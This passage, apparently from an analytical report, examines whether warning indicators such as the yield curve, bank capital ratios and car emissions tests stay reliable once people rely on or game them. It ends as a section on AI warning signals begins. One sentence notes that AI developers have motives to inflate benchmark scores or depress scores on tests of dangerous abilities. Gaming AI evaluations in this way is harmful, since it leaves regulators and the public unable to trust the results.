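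Some evidence fits this pattern. Between 1970 and 1991, the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation and output better than commercial forecasters. D'Agostino and Whelan found that in 1992–2001 it kept its advantage only for inflation, and only over a very short horizon. Both the Fed and commercial forecasters also did much worse than before relative to naive forecasting methods. Successful policy would have this effect, because it removes the predictable part of inflation and leaves the surprises. But a change in the economy could have had the same effect, and we can't tell from the drop in performance alone which was responsible.

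The problem is worse if the bank can't observe *s* and has to rely on a private forecaster who can. Suppose *s* is three points. If the forecaster announces three, the bank will cancel the inflation and the forecast will be wrong. If the forecaster announces zero, the bank will do nothing and inflation will be three. If the bank instead tightens by one point for each point in the forecast, the forecaster can correctly announce 1.5, because the bank's response removes the other 1.5. But the bank can work out that the real pressure is twice the forecast, so it should tighten by two points for each point forecast. The forecaster, knowing this, announces one. The bank should then tighten by three points for each point forecast, and so on without end.

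In this example, no forecast and policy are best responses to each other. Bernanke and Woodford's *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) finds that the same is typically true in a fuller model when a central bank strictly targets private forecasts. It concludes that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank still needs its own model of how the economy works.

An authority's response can also make a mistaken belief come true. In another of Woodford's examples, a central bank creates more money whenever short-term interest rates rise relative to longer-term ones, because it takes the rise as a sign that people want to hold more money. If the bank responds strongly enough, an unfounded expectation of inflation can push up short-term rates and lead the bank to create the money that causes the inflation.

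Woodford's main practical point is that an indicator based on people's expectations is more fragile than one that measures the causes of an event. An indicator that measures causes rises with them whether or not anyone expects the event. Bond yields and published forecasts rise because people expect it. If people trust the authorities to prevent the event, they will stop expecting it, and these indicators will stay low while the underlying danger grows. Blood tests and tests of what an AI model can do both measure causes.

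*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows when an authority can learn from share prices even though they depend on expectations. Its leading example is a company board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement would add $10 million to the company's value, and the board wants to make one only if the company would otherwise be worth less than $50 million. Investors know this, so a company worth $45 million under its current chief executive will trade at $55 million because they expect a replacement. A company worth $55 million under a good chief executive will trade at the same price, so the board can't tell the two apart from the price alone.

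The board also can't pick a response to a price of $55 million. If it never acted at that price, the weaker company would trade at $45 million. The board would then see the problem and act, which would send the price back up to $55 million.

The board can avoid this problem if it has some information of its own. Suppose its private estimate of the company's value is never off by more than $4 million. The estimate will be between $41 million and $49 million for the weaker company, and between $51 million and $59 million for the stronger one. These ranges don't overlap, so the board can use the price and the estimate together to tell which company it has. In general, the estimate's largest possible error has to be less than half of what the intervention adds, which here means less than $5 million.

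Even below that limit, a board with only moderately good information may intervene too often. If investors expect it to replace some adequate chief executives, the share prices of those executives' companies rise and become harder to distinguish from those of weaker companies. A board with very poor information can't use the price at all. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, because dealers would lose money by quoting a price. They suggest the board could watch several kinds of securities, publish what it knows, or set up a market on whether it will intervene.

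Prices remain informative if the intervention makes the security less valuable. When a bank regulator forces a quick sale of assets to protect depositors, the expected intervention pushes a weak bank's share price down further, so a lower price always means a weaker bank. The price is ambiguous only when investors expect to be rescued. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) examines a separate problem with incentives. If a government acts on prices to fix a problem, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know about it, and less information reaches the price.

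### Telling an averted event from a false alarm

Telling an averted event from a false alarm requires, at a minimum, a record of what people did after each alarm and when. If the event didn't happen and nobody had responded in time to matter, the alarm was false. A timely response doesn't prove that the event was averted, since people also respond to false alarms.

The cleanest comparison would be an experiment that withheld some alarms at random. In the 100-period example, events would follow 47% of the withheld alarms and 24% of those passed on, and the gap would measure the events averted. But the example has only 17 alarms. If eight were withheld and nine passed on, about four events would be expected in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 120 alarms. Crises are too rare for central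 banks to collect that many. A hospital could, although withholding warnings from patients would raise ethical problems.

An experiment would also measure only the net effect. If alarms averted four events and caused four others, the two groups would have the same event rate.

Where nobody can run an experiment, a change in how people respond can help show whether a warning affected the outcome. In Merton's example from American labour relations, white trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion caused much of the strikebreaking, because it shut thousands of Black workers out of other jobs. In industries where unions had begun to admit them, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. Researchers could similarly compare places or periods where a warning indicator raised similar alarms but people responded differently.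 The cases would need to be closely matched, because people tend to respond most strongly when the danger looks greatest.

The most direct evidence is a separate measurement of the danger, taken after the alarm but before the response takes effect. A hospital can test a patient's blood before treatment starts, and a bank supervisor can inspect a lender's loans before ordering it to raise capital. If such checks correctly identified the four averted events among the 13 apparent false alarms in the example, the indicator's precision would return to 47%. But even a confirmed danger might have passed without a response. To estimate how many events people averted, researchers also need to know how often equally severe dangers led to an event when nobody intervened.

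## The yield curve and other recession signals

The United States has had four recessions since Harvey's 1986 thesis, and the yield curve inverted before each of them. It inverted again in 2022, but no recession followed. Few other well-known warning signals have a record from both before and after they were published, although this record is short and people count it in different ways.

### Why the curve inverts

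Harvey's signal uses the yield spread, which is the interest rate on a 10-year US government bond minus the rate on a 3-month bill. The curve is inverted when the spread is negative. He counts an inversion only after it has lasted a full quarter.

To see how long-term rates can fall below short-term ones, suppose a one-year bond pays 5% today and investors expect one-year bonds to pay 3% next year. Anyone with money to lend for two years can buy a two-year bond or two one-year bonds in a row. The choices are about equally attractive if the two-year bond pays 4% a year, which is a point less than the one-year bond. In general,

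long rate = average of expected short rates + term premium,

where the term premium is the extra return that investors want for tying up their money. The premium is usually positive, so the curve normally slopes upward, and it tends to invert only when investors expect short rates to fall a good deal.

Central banks usually cut short rates when the economy is weak, so an inversion partly reflects investors' fear of a recession. But it could precede recessions even if investors had no foresight. *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?* (Haubrich 2020), a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes two other explanations. A central bank that is fighting inflation raises short rates, which flattens the curve at once and slows growth later. A flat curve may also weaken the economy itself, because banks pay short-term rates to depositors and earn long-term rates on loans. When the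 gap narrows, lending is less profitable and banks may lend less.

The spread therefore measures both tight monetary policy, which is a cause of recessions, and investors' expectations. Woodford's argument suggests that the expectations part is more fragile. Economists have tried to find out which part predicts recessions, and Haubrich reports mixed results.

### How to count to eight

In January 2023, Harvey told Bloomberg News that his indicator was "8 for 8" since 1968, with no false alarms (*Pioneering Yield-Curve Economist Sees US Able to Dodge Recession*, 2023). The starting date matters because the curve also inverted in 1966. Growth slowed afterwards, but the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, doesn't list a recession then. Haubrich calls this the most prominent false positive, though he notes that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz counted a recession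 from 1966 in their history of monetary trends.

Some of the eight successes are also less clear than they sound. In Haubrich's quarterly data, the spread fell before every recession but went below zero before most of them, not all. Whether it went below zero before the 1990 recession depends on which yields are used and the period over which they're averaged. Harvey's 1989 model, which used the spread to forecast growth, didn't predict a recession for 1990. The 2020 recession followed an inversion in 2019, but its immediate cause was a pandemic. The pseudonymous blogger New Deal democrat points out in *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026) that we'll never know whether there would have been a recession that year without the pandemic.

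If we accept all eight and add the two failures, the record looks like this.

| | Inversions followed by a recession | Inversions not followed by one |
|---|---|---|
| Before Harvey's thesis | 4 (1969–70, 1973–75, 1980, 1981–82) | 1 (1966) |
| After Harvey's thesis | 4 (1990–91, 2001, 2007–09, 2020) | 1 (2022) |

Precision was four in five both before and after the thesis. This shows no sign of a publication effect, but five alarms are too few to rule out a large one. An indicator whose precision had dropped to 60% would still be right on at least four of five alarms about a third of the time.

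Inversions received some publicity in the earlier period too. Haubrich found a 1965 study that reported inversions near the peaks of business cycles, and a 1978 article that interpreted an inversion as a sign that the market expected a mild recession in 1979. There was less agreement then about what an inversion meant, and a writer in 1957 had taken one as a sign of growth.

### Forecasters who knew the signal and didn't use it

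For a publication effect to occur, people have to do something with what they have learned. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, examined whether professional forecasters did. Every quarter since late 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked a panel, typically of about 34 people, for the probability that US output (real GDP) will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams compared the panel's average answers with those from a very simple model,

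chance that GDP falls = *N*(α + β × spread),

where *N* is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are fitted to past data. To keep the contest fair, they refitted the model each quarter on data from 1955 up to that point, and gave it only the previous quarter's spread.

They counted any single quarter of falling GDP as a recession quarter, which is the event the survey asks about. This is cruder than the official definition. It matches 14 of the 21 official recession quarters in their period and adds five others. The table gives the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if GDP fell and 0 if it didn't.

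| Forecast for | Survey, 1968–2007 | Yield curve, 1968–2007 | Survey, 1988–2007 | Yield curve, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.165 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.151 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.258 | 0.206 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

The forecasters did better on the current quarter, for which they had fresh news about jobs and sales. The curve is a poor guide at that range because the central bank often starts cutting rates once a recession begins, so the curve can slope upward as it does in normal times even in the middle of a recession. At three and four quarters ahead, the yield-curve model was more accurate, including after 1987, when papers on the curve's predictive power were already circulating widely. When Rudebusch and Williams combined the two forecasts in different proportions, the best combination for four quarters ahead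 in the later period gave the forecasters' predictions no weight.

However, the later period is a weak test of the curve as a warning signal, because GDP fell in only four of its 77 quarters, three of them around the 1990–91 recession and one in 2001. A constant forecast of a 5% chance would have had a root mean squared error (a measure that penalises large misses more heavily) of 0.222. At four quarters ahead, the model's error was 0.220 and the forecasters' was 0.259. The model also outperformed the forecasters in the quarters when GDP fell, but much of its advantage came from the other quarters. Through two long expansions, the forecasters kept reporting about a 20% chance that GDP would be falling a year later, while the model gave lower odds. The comparison is better evidence that forecasters neglected the curve than that the curve kept its predictive power.

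According to Rudebusch and Williams, forecasters often acknowledged the yield curve's record but argued that it didn't apply this time, because the economy had changed or something unusual was affecting interest rates. Many people can watch a published signal without relying on it, and if they discount it, their reactions are unlikely to make it stop working. The survey covers only forecasters, though, and companies and investors may have taken the curve more seriously.

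Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the comparison and got the same result. They added the 2007–09 recession, changed the starting and ending dates, and tried other measures of output. The entry *Forecasting Recessions* in FORRT's replication database also lists a successful 2024 replication by Coe and Vahey, who found that the spread and a measure of financial conditions both do relatively well at longer horizons. These checks make it less likely that the original result was a statistical fluke of its setup, but they mostly cover the same recessions as the original.

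### A decline that began before the publicity

The curve's power to forecast growth rates, as opposed to recessions, did weaken around the time it became known. Haubrich and a colleague found in 1996 that, of the predictors they compared, the spread was the best at forecasting growth a year ahead over 1965–1995 but the worst over the last ten of those years.

One statistical test dates the break in the yield curve's ability to predict real GDP to early 1984, and a second study finds weak evidence of a break in September 1983 for industrial production. Both dates come before Harvey's thesis, so publicity can't have started the decline, although it could have added to it. The second study found no break in the curve's ability to predict recessions.

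Monetary policy is a more plausible cause. In most of the models that Haubrich surveys, the link between the curve and later growth depends on how strongly the central bank responds to inflation and output, so a change in policy can strengthen or weaken the signal. One study of the period after 1982 puts more weight on a change in the kinds of shocks hitting the economy, but neither explanation depends on people watching the yield curve.

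Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, also looked to monetary policy. *Does a downward-sloping yield curve predict a recession?* (Goodhart, 2007) describes his work with Luca Benati of the European Central Bank on US and British data going back to the gold standard. They measured what the spread adds to a growth forecast that already uses short-term rates, inflation and past output. Goodhart argued that when people understand how the central bank behaves, they can work out much of the future path of short rates from those other figures, and the spread adds nothing. When they are unsure, investors demand a larger premium on long-term bonds, which keeps long rates higher than they should be and pushes output down further.

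The spread's extra predictive power appeared in several periods that fit this account. In the United States these included 1910–13, when politicians were debating whether to create the Federal Reserve, and 1979–82, when the Fed under Paul Volcker was forcing down inflation. In Britain it appeared in 1990–92, around the time the country joined the European exchange-rate system and was forced out of it. But Goodhart also reported that the extra power rose somewhat in the early 2000s, when policy was well established, and he could only suggest that something from abroad or a search for higher returns was holding down long rates. Haubrich and Michael Bordo, meanwhile, found that the curve did help to forecast American output between 1875 and 1913, most of which Goodhart treats as a stable period in which it added nothing.

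Goodhart wrote in September 2007 that the yield curve's predictive power might have largely disappeared, and noted that US growth had fallen only a little since the curve inverted in 2006. A severe US recession began that December. The recession doesn't refute his claim, which was about what the curve adds to other data, but the inversion that had looked like a false alarm turned out to be early.

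### The inversion of 2022

In May 2022 the spread was as high as 2.34 percentage points. By mid-November it was negative, and in December it reached nearly minus one point. In January 2023 Harvey told Bloomberg News that the indicator was at "code red" but that he believed its signal was false. One reason was that the curve's record was well known, so companies and consumers would save more and put off big investments, which would help the economy avoid a real slump. He also thought that workers who lost their jobs would quickly find others, since employers were short of staff. The main risk he saw was that the Fed would raise rates too far.

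The Fed kept raising rates, to between 5.25% and 5.5%. Rosen (2024) reports in *The inventor of the market's most famous recession indicator is confident* that Harvey had changed his mind by January 2024. He said his optimism had depended on the Fed stopping, and he now thought much slower growth was likely. He still thought the indicator's fame mattered, but now as a reason to expect a slowdown, because companies' reactions made the curve "causal". He said the indicator could one day lose its ability to forecast, but he didn't think it had yet.

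Woods and Ma reported that by October 2024, the wait for a recession after the yield curve inverted had passed 23 months, the longest previous gap between an inversion and a recession. According to New Deal democrat, there had still been no recession as of June 2026.

Harvey's statements don't contradict each other, because caution can make a recession either more or less likely. But the yield curve's fame can then explain any result, so no result supports the explanation. It would be testable if it predicted something more specific, such as that companies whose managers follow the yield curve cut investment more after an inversion than similar companies whose managers don't. Harvey makes no such comparison in his interviews.

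### Why no recession came

The best evidence that companies became cautious is the wave of job cuts at technology firms in early 2023, which Woods and Ma mention alongside Harvey's account. But borrowing costs had risen steeply by then, so companies had good reason to cut back whether or not they had heard of the yield curve.

The blogger New Deal democrat blames fiscal policy for the failed signals of 1966 and 2022. Both came after government spending had given the economy an unusually large boost. In the 1960s the money went to the military and social programmes, and in 2021 pandemic payments helped to raise retail spending abruptly by 15%. This would explain both failures even if wide attention to the signals had no effect. But the explanation rests on two cases that the blogger noticed after the fact, and nobody appears to have tested it statistically against the other explanations.

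The same post contains evidence on whether fame spoiled the yield curve, although its author doesn't use it that way. Four indicators that the economist Geoffrey Moore identified in the 1980s are based on corporate bonds, profits relative to labour costs, the money supply adjusted for inflation, and housing permits. All four were negative together about a year before each recession since 1960, and also in 1966, in 2022, and between December 2024 and May 2025. Few people outside forecasting follow them. If fame had merely spoiled the information in the yield curve, these four should not have all turned negative in 2022. They did, so the cause of the curve's 2022 signal probably wasn't peculiar to the curve. This doesn't rule out Harvey's first account, because if cautious companies had prevented a recession that was otherwise coming, every indicator that had correctly signalled it would look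 wrong.

Long-term interest rates may also have been artificially low. Joseph Carson, an economist writing for Haver Analytics in 2023, argued that the curve can't mean the same thing when the Fed is a huge buyer of bonds. The Fed had doubled its balance sheet to more than $8 trillion in three years, partly to hold long-term rates down. Haubrich's survey offers some support for the idea, citing a study which found that growth in the United States and Britain rose when bond purchases narrowed the spread. An inversion caused by such purchases would be a poor sign of recession. But the purchases would have had to lower the 10-year rate by nearly a full percentage point to explain the whole inversion of December 2022. Correcting the spread for such distortions also hasn't clearly improved its forecasts, and forecasters had cited similar special factors when they dismissed the curve before earlier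 recessions.

### What nine alarms can show

The last explanation is chance, and it needs no change in the economy or in people's behaviour. If the curve's true precision is *p*, and the alarms are independent of one another, then

chance of eight correct alarms in a row = *p*⁸.

A signal with a true precision of 69% has about a 5% chance of being right eight times out of eight. By the usual 5% standard, that record is therefore compatible with a true precision as low as 69%. Including the 2022 failure lowers this limit to 57%, and including the 1966 failure as well lowers it to 49%.

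The yield curve was also likely to give a false alarm eventually. If its precision had always been 90%, the chance of at least one false alarm in nine signals would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Harvey told Woods and Ma that false signals from such a simple model were inevitable.

Whether the failure is evidence of a publication effect depends on when the effect began. Suppose fame cut the curve's precision from 90% to 60%. If this happened shortly before 2022, the one alarm since then had a 40% chance of being false, compared with 10% if nothing had changed. The false alarm would then be four times as likely with a publication effect as without one, which is modest evidence for the effect. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance of such an effect should now put it at 50%. But if the effect began in the late 1980s, the four correct alarms count too. The chance of four correct alarms and one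 false one is 26% at a precision of 60% and 33% at 90%, so the record would slightly favour no effect. The curve became famous gradually, and nobody can say which calculation is right.

### The Sahm rule and the Conference Board index

Two other well-known signals have also failed in recent years, and neither failure needs fame to explain it.

The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, signals that a recession has probably begun when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. It therefore gives almost no advance warning. Unemployment crossed the threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. The rule does not distinguish between unemployment that rises because employers lay people off and unemployment that rises because more people start looking for work. In 2024 the labour force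 was growing.

Sahm had suggested using the rule to trigger automatic payments to households. If Congress had adopted the idea, the payments might have prevented the recessions the rule signaled. Congress didn't adopt it, so this can't explain why no recession followed the rule's 2024 signal.

The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes a Leading Economic Index that combines several series, such as building permits and manufacturers' orders. It replaces components that stop working. Haver Analytics reports that 40% of the series in the index in the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, for example, the Conference Board added a measure of credit conditions and a survey of new orders, and dropped the money supply and a measure of delivery times. The yield spread was added in 1996, according to Haubrich, and the Conference Board later adjusted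 how the index uses it to capture inversions better.

Replacing components may keep an index useful, but it makes the index's history misleading. If its makers recalculate past values with today's components, they include series that they chose because those series would have predicted past downturns. The same kind of selection makes a newly published stock predictor look better than it is. People who relied on the index at the time had a different version, and Haver Analytics cites studies in which nearly half of the downturns that such indexes predicted never came.

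The index also depends partly on the yield curve. Carson pointed out in June 2023 that the inversion was lowering the index, so anyone who treated the two negative signals as separate warnings was partly counting the same one twice.

### The signals in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, none of the three signals clearly pointed to a recession. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) puts the Sahm rule at zero. It puts the gap between 10-year and 2-year bond rates, a common alternative to Harvey's spread, at 0.22 percentage points, which isn't far above an inversion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026) had the gap at 0.19 points two days earlier, down from more than 0.70.

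The Leading Economic Index stood at 99.5 in August, slightly below its 2016 average (Conference Board, 2026). It was flat in September (BFM Bourse, *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre*) and fell 0.3% in October, mainly because of weak building permits (Mark, 2026, *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble*). That left it 0.1% higher than six months earlier but 0.5% lower than a year earlier. Output grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter, though Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows employment lagging well behind and consumer spending flat over the latest two months.

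## Measures that are gamed by those they judge

Banks and carmakers must meet limits on measurements of their own businesses, so they have a reason to game them, unlike companies that only watch the yield curve. Researchers can compare the official figures with what later happened to the banks or with what the cars emitted on the road.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known warning about such measures comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the troubled results in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*), which became known as Goodhart's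 law.

Suppose spending has always grown in step with bank deposits, and a central bank tries to slow spending by capping deposits. Banks and their customers can move money into accounts that the cap doesn't cover. Spending can then keep growing while the capped deposits stay flat, so those deposits no longer track spending.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a similar idea in 1974, and he argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) that the more decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Test scores are a good guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence. If teachers aim at the scores instead, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

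The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. For example, unemployment may have been low whenever prices rose unexpectedly fast. If a government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers will come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs won't last.

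Goodhart was concerned with an authority that loses a relationship it was using for control. Campbell's law adds that people corrupt the measure and harm the work it is meant to measure. In Lucas's critique, nobody has to distort a statistic or even know which ones the authority uses. The inflation and unemployment figures in the example remain accurate, and only the relationship between them changes.

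People can game a measure only if they have both a reason to change the reading and a way to do it. None of these arguments therefore implies that attention alone spoils a measure. A farmer whose insurance pays out in dry years would gain from a low rainfall figure, but can't change it without tampering with the gauge. The US Federal Reserve can move the yield curve by buying bonds, but it doesn't have to meet a target for the curve's slope.

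### Four ways a measure can fail

Measures can also fail when nobody is gaming them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that relying on a measure can break its link with the goal.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for error, which is a problem with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates usually won't be the best players. For the same reason, people who predicted stocks well by luck do worse later.

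In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary values no longer holds at extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the worst storms do more damage than people would expect from its readings.

The *causal* variant occurs when the authority's own actions change the relationship. A company that uses wind records to choose a site may build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

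Only the *adversarial* variant involves someone with different aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Here the reward created the motive. In other cases, people already have their own aims and exploit a measure that they know an authority will use. Manheim and Garrabrant consider these cases the closest to Campbell's law. An adversary can also deliberately cause any of the other three failures.

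*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional errors don't seem to be what Goodhart meant. The second objection is fair, because those errors would occur even if nobody reacted to the measure.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are fairly common, because the highest scores may then come mostly from error.

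### Bank capital before the 2008 crisis

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, such as loans, in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets.

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. If the bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, its leverage ratio is 4%. If its risk weights average 50%, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%.

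The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank rules, had only five risk weights. Regulators let banks use their own models for trading risks from 1996, and a 2004 revision extended this to loans. If the bank in the example adopts a model that lowers its average weight to 40%, its risk-weighted ratio rises from 8% to 10%, although its loans and capital are the same.

The Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared how well the two ratios at the end of 2006 predicted which banks would fail in the financial crisis.

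| | Large banks worldwide | US banks with insured deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | About 100 | About 8,500, mostly small |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Higher leverage ratio, fewer failures? | Yes | No clear link |
| Higher risk-weighted ratio, fewer failures? | No clear link | Yes |

Among the large banks, those that failed or needed government intervention had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, than the survivors. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. With only 100 banks, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the risk-weighted ratio was uninformative, and its estimated effect was in the expected direction.

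The result doesn't prove gaming either. Haldane and Madouros say the detailed rules gave banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage", but they put more weight on the rules' complexity. A large bank might have to estimate thousands of risk figures from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one crisis cycle, so even an honest bank could easily have underestimated its risks.

The reversal among US banks may be a better example of Goodhart's law. Those banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which treats a safe government bond and a risky loan alike. A bank could meet the minimum and still seek higher returns by replacing safe assets with risky ones. Haldane and Madouros suggest this as one explanation for the reversal. The other is that small banks' risks are simpler, so risk weights describe them better.

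One of their regressions includes both ratios. Among US banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with a *higher* leverage ratio were more likely to fail. This looks odd, but it follows from the definitions, because

leverage ratio = risk-weighted ratio × average risk weight.

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must have riskier assets, as measured by the weights. We would expect this if the leverage rule had pushed banks towards risk. But some banks might have chosen riskier loans without the rule, and we can't determine how many from the regression.

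In a follow-up, Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators, such as leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits, often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex ones. This supports the finding about prediction but doesn't show how much of the complex ratios' weakness came from gaming.

The next Basel agreement, in 2010, added an international leverage ratio to the risk-weighted one. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain that different requirements are meant to address different weaknesses. For instance, a bank that meets the leverage limit by buying riskier assets will lower its risk-weighted ratio, as long as the weights reflect the risk. Haldane was not convinced that they would, and told American Banker (*U.K.'s Haldane*) that the new agreement had improved the definition of capital but made hardly any progress on risk weights.

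### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Researchers can measure the distortion more directly for cars. The European Union adopted limits on new cars' average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2009, and it uses laboratory tests to check whether carmakers comply. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more than their official figures, and those registered in 2016 emitted 37% more.

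Much of this gap was probably legal. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), an earlier ICCT report, found that carmakers appeared to be using leeway in the test rules. The test's designers had not meant it to measure average fuel use.

In 2017 the EU began to introduce a more realistic laboratory test. For cars registered in 2018, data from a website where drivers record their fuel use showed a gap of 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The new test improved the official figures but didn't make the cars cleaner, and the gap soon began to widen again. In the website's data, it had reached 12% for cars registered in 2023. On-board meters gave 19% for that year, perhaps because they cover more company cars.

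| | Fall in official CO2 | Estimated fall on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020, old test | 26% | 12% |
| 2018–2023, new test | 28% | 15% |
| 2018–2023, new test, without zero-emission cars | 16% | 1% |

Cars therefore did improve on the road between 2009 and 2020, but by less than half as much as the official figures showed. After 2018, nearly all the real improvement came from electric cars.

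The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or an engine. Those registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. The main cause is that the official formula overestimates how much of the driving is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If owners drive only 20% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 120 grams, or 300% more. Carmakers benefit from this without manipulating the test. The EU made the formula more realistic in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

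Regulators went further with nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute city air. Successive European standards cut the limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to the EU's Joint Research Centre. But emissions from new diesel cars rose for a long time as the limits tightened, TU Dresden (2025) reports. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had used software that let its cars pass laboratory tests while polluting far more on the road.

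From September 2017, new models also had to pass a road test with portable measuring equipment. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and were due to tighten to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020 (ICCT 2016).

TU Dresden credits the road tests with finally making diesel cars meet requirements. But most of the newer diesel cars measured at the roadside in Edinburgh and Glasgow still exceeded the limit. They emitted about 60% less than the generation from before the road tests, which had emitted four to eight times its limits on average. The findings differ partly because a car could pass the road test while emitting twice the laboratory limit.

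The road test may not be the only reason emissions fell, since carmakers were also under pressure from the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen repaired its older 1.6-litre diesel cars with a simple part and a software update, which cut their NOx emissions by 36% without a new test or a new engine.

### When gaming pays

A company that faces a limit can make a real improvement, change only the reading, or miss the limit and accept the consequences. If it cares only about money, it will game the measure when

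cost of moving the reading + chance of detection × penalty

is less than both the cost of a real improvement and the gain from meeting the limit.

Suppose meeting an emissions limit is worth €500 per car to a carmaker. A real improvement costs €300 per car, while gaming the test with software that recognises it costs €5. If the chance of detection is 1% and the penalty is €5,000 per car, gaming costs €55 on average, much less than the real improvement. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, gaming costs €505 on average, and the real improvement is cheaper.

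High stakes give a company a reason to change its reading, but they don't determine whether it improves or cheats. Without the €500 gain, the carmaker would do neither. A narrow test that the company knows in advance makes gaming cheaper, because the company only has to perform well under those conditions. Weak checks lower the expected penalty, which is zero if the trick is legal, as the flexibilities in the old CO2 test were. Gaming is therefore likely to be severe when the stakes are high, the test is narrow and known, the reading is cheap to change and the checks are weak.

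The car industry had all four before 2015. The road test made it harder for cars to be clean only during testing, which made real improvement more attractive. Large banks also had a lot to gain from lower risk weights, and supervisors would have struggled to check models with thousands of estimated figures. High stakes can also lead to real progress where gaming is hard. An electric car has no exhaust, so its maker can't lower those emissions further by choosing favourable test conditions.

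### Which way the reading moves

Gaming moves a reading towards whatever the rules reward. Banks that game their capital ratios report figures that are too high, while carmakers that game emissions tests report figures that are too low. An AI developer can have both motives, because a high benchmark score may attract customers, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities may force it to delay a product.

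For an early-warning indicator, the direction determines which errors become more common. Suppose that, in the earlier 100-period example, alarms hurt the people who can influence the reading, and these people suppress half of all alarms, correct and false alike. The hit rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, but precision stays at 47%, so checking only how often alarms were right would not reveal the problem.

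If an alarm brings a reward instead, such as emergency funding, people have a reason to set it off. If false alarms rose from 9 to 27, the hit rate would stay at 80%, but precision would fall to 23%. This kind of gaming becomes apparent fairly quickly because the predicted events keep failing to happen. Suppressed alarms can go unnoticed until an event arrives without warning, unless someone measures the danger in another way, as researchers did when they tested diesel cars on the road.

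## Which AI warning signals are published and what record they have

The public signals of AI progress are much newer than the yield curve. The best known dates from March 2025 and, like most of the others, measures what models can already do. It is clear how researchers produce each number, but not what event it should warn of or how often it has been right.

### The time horizon

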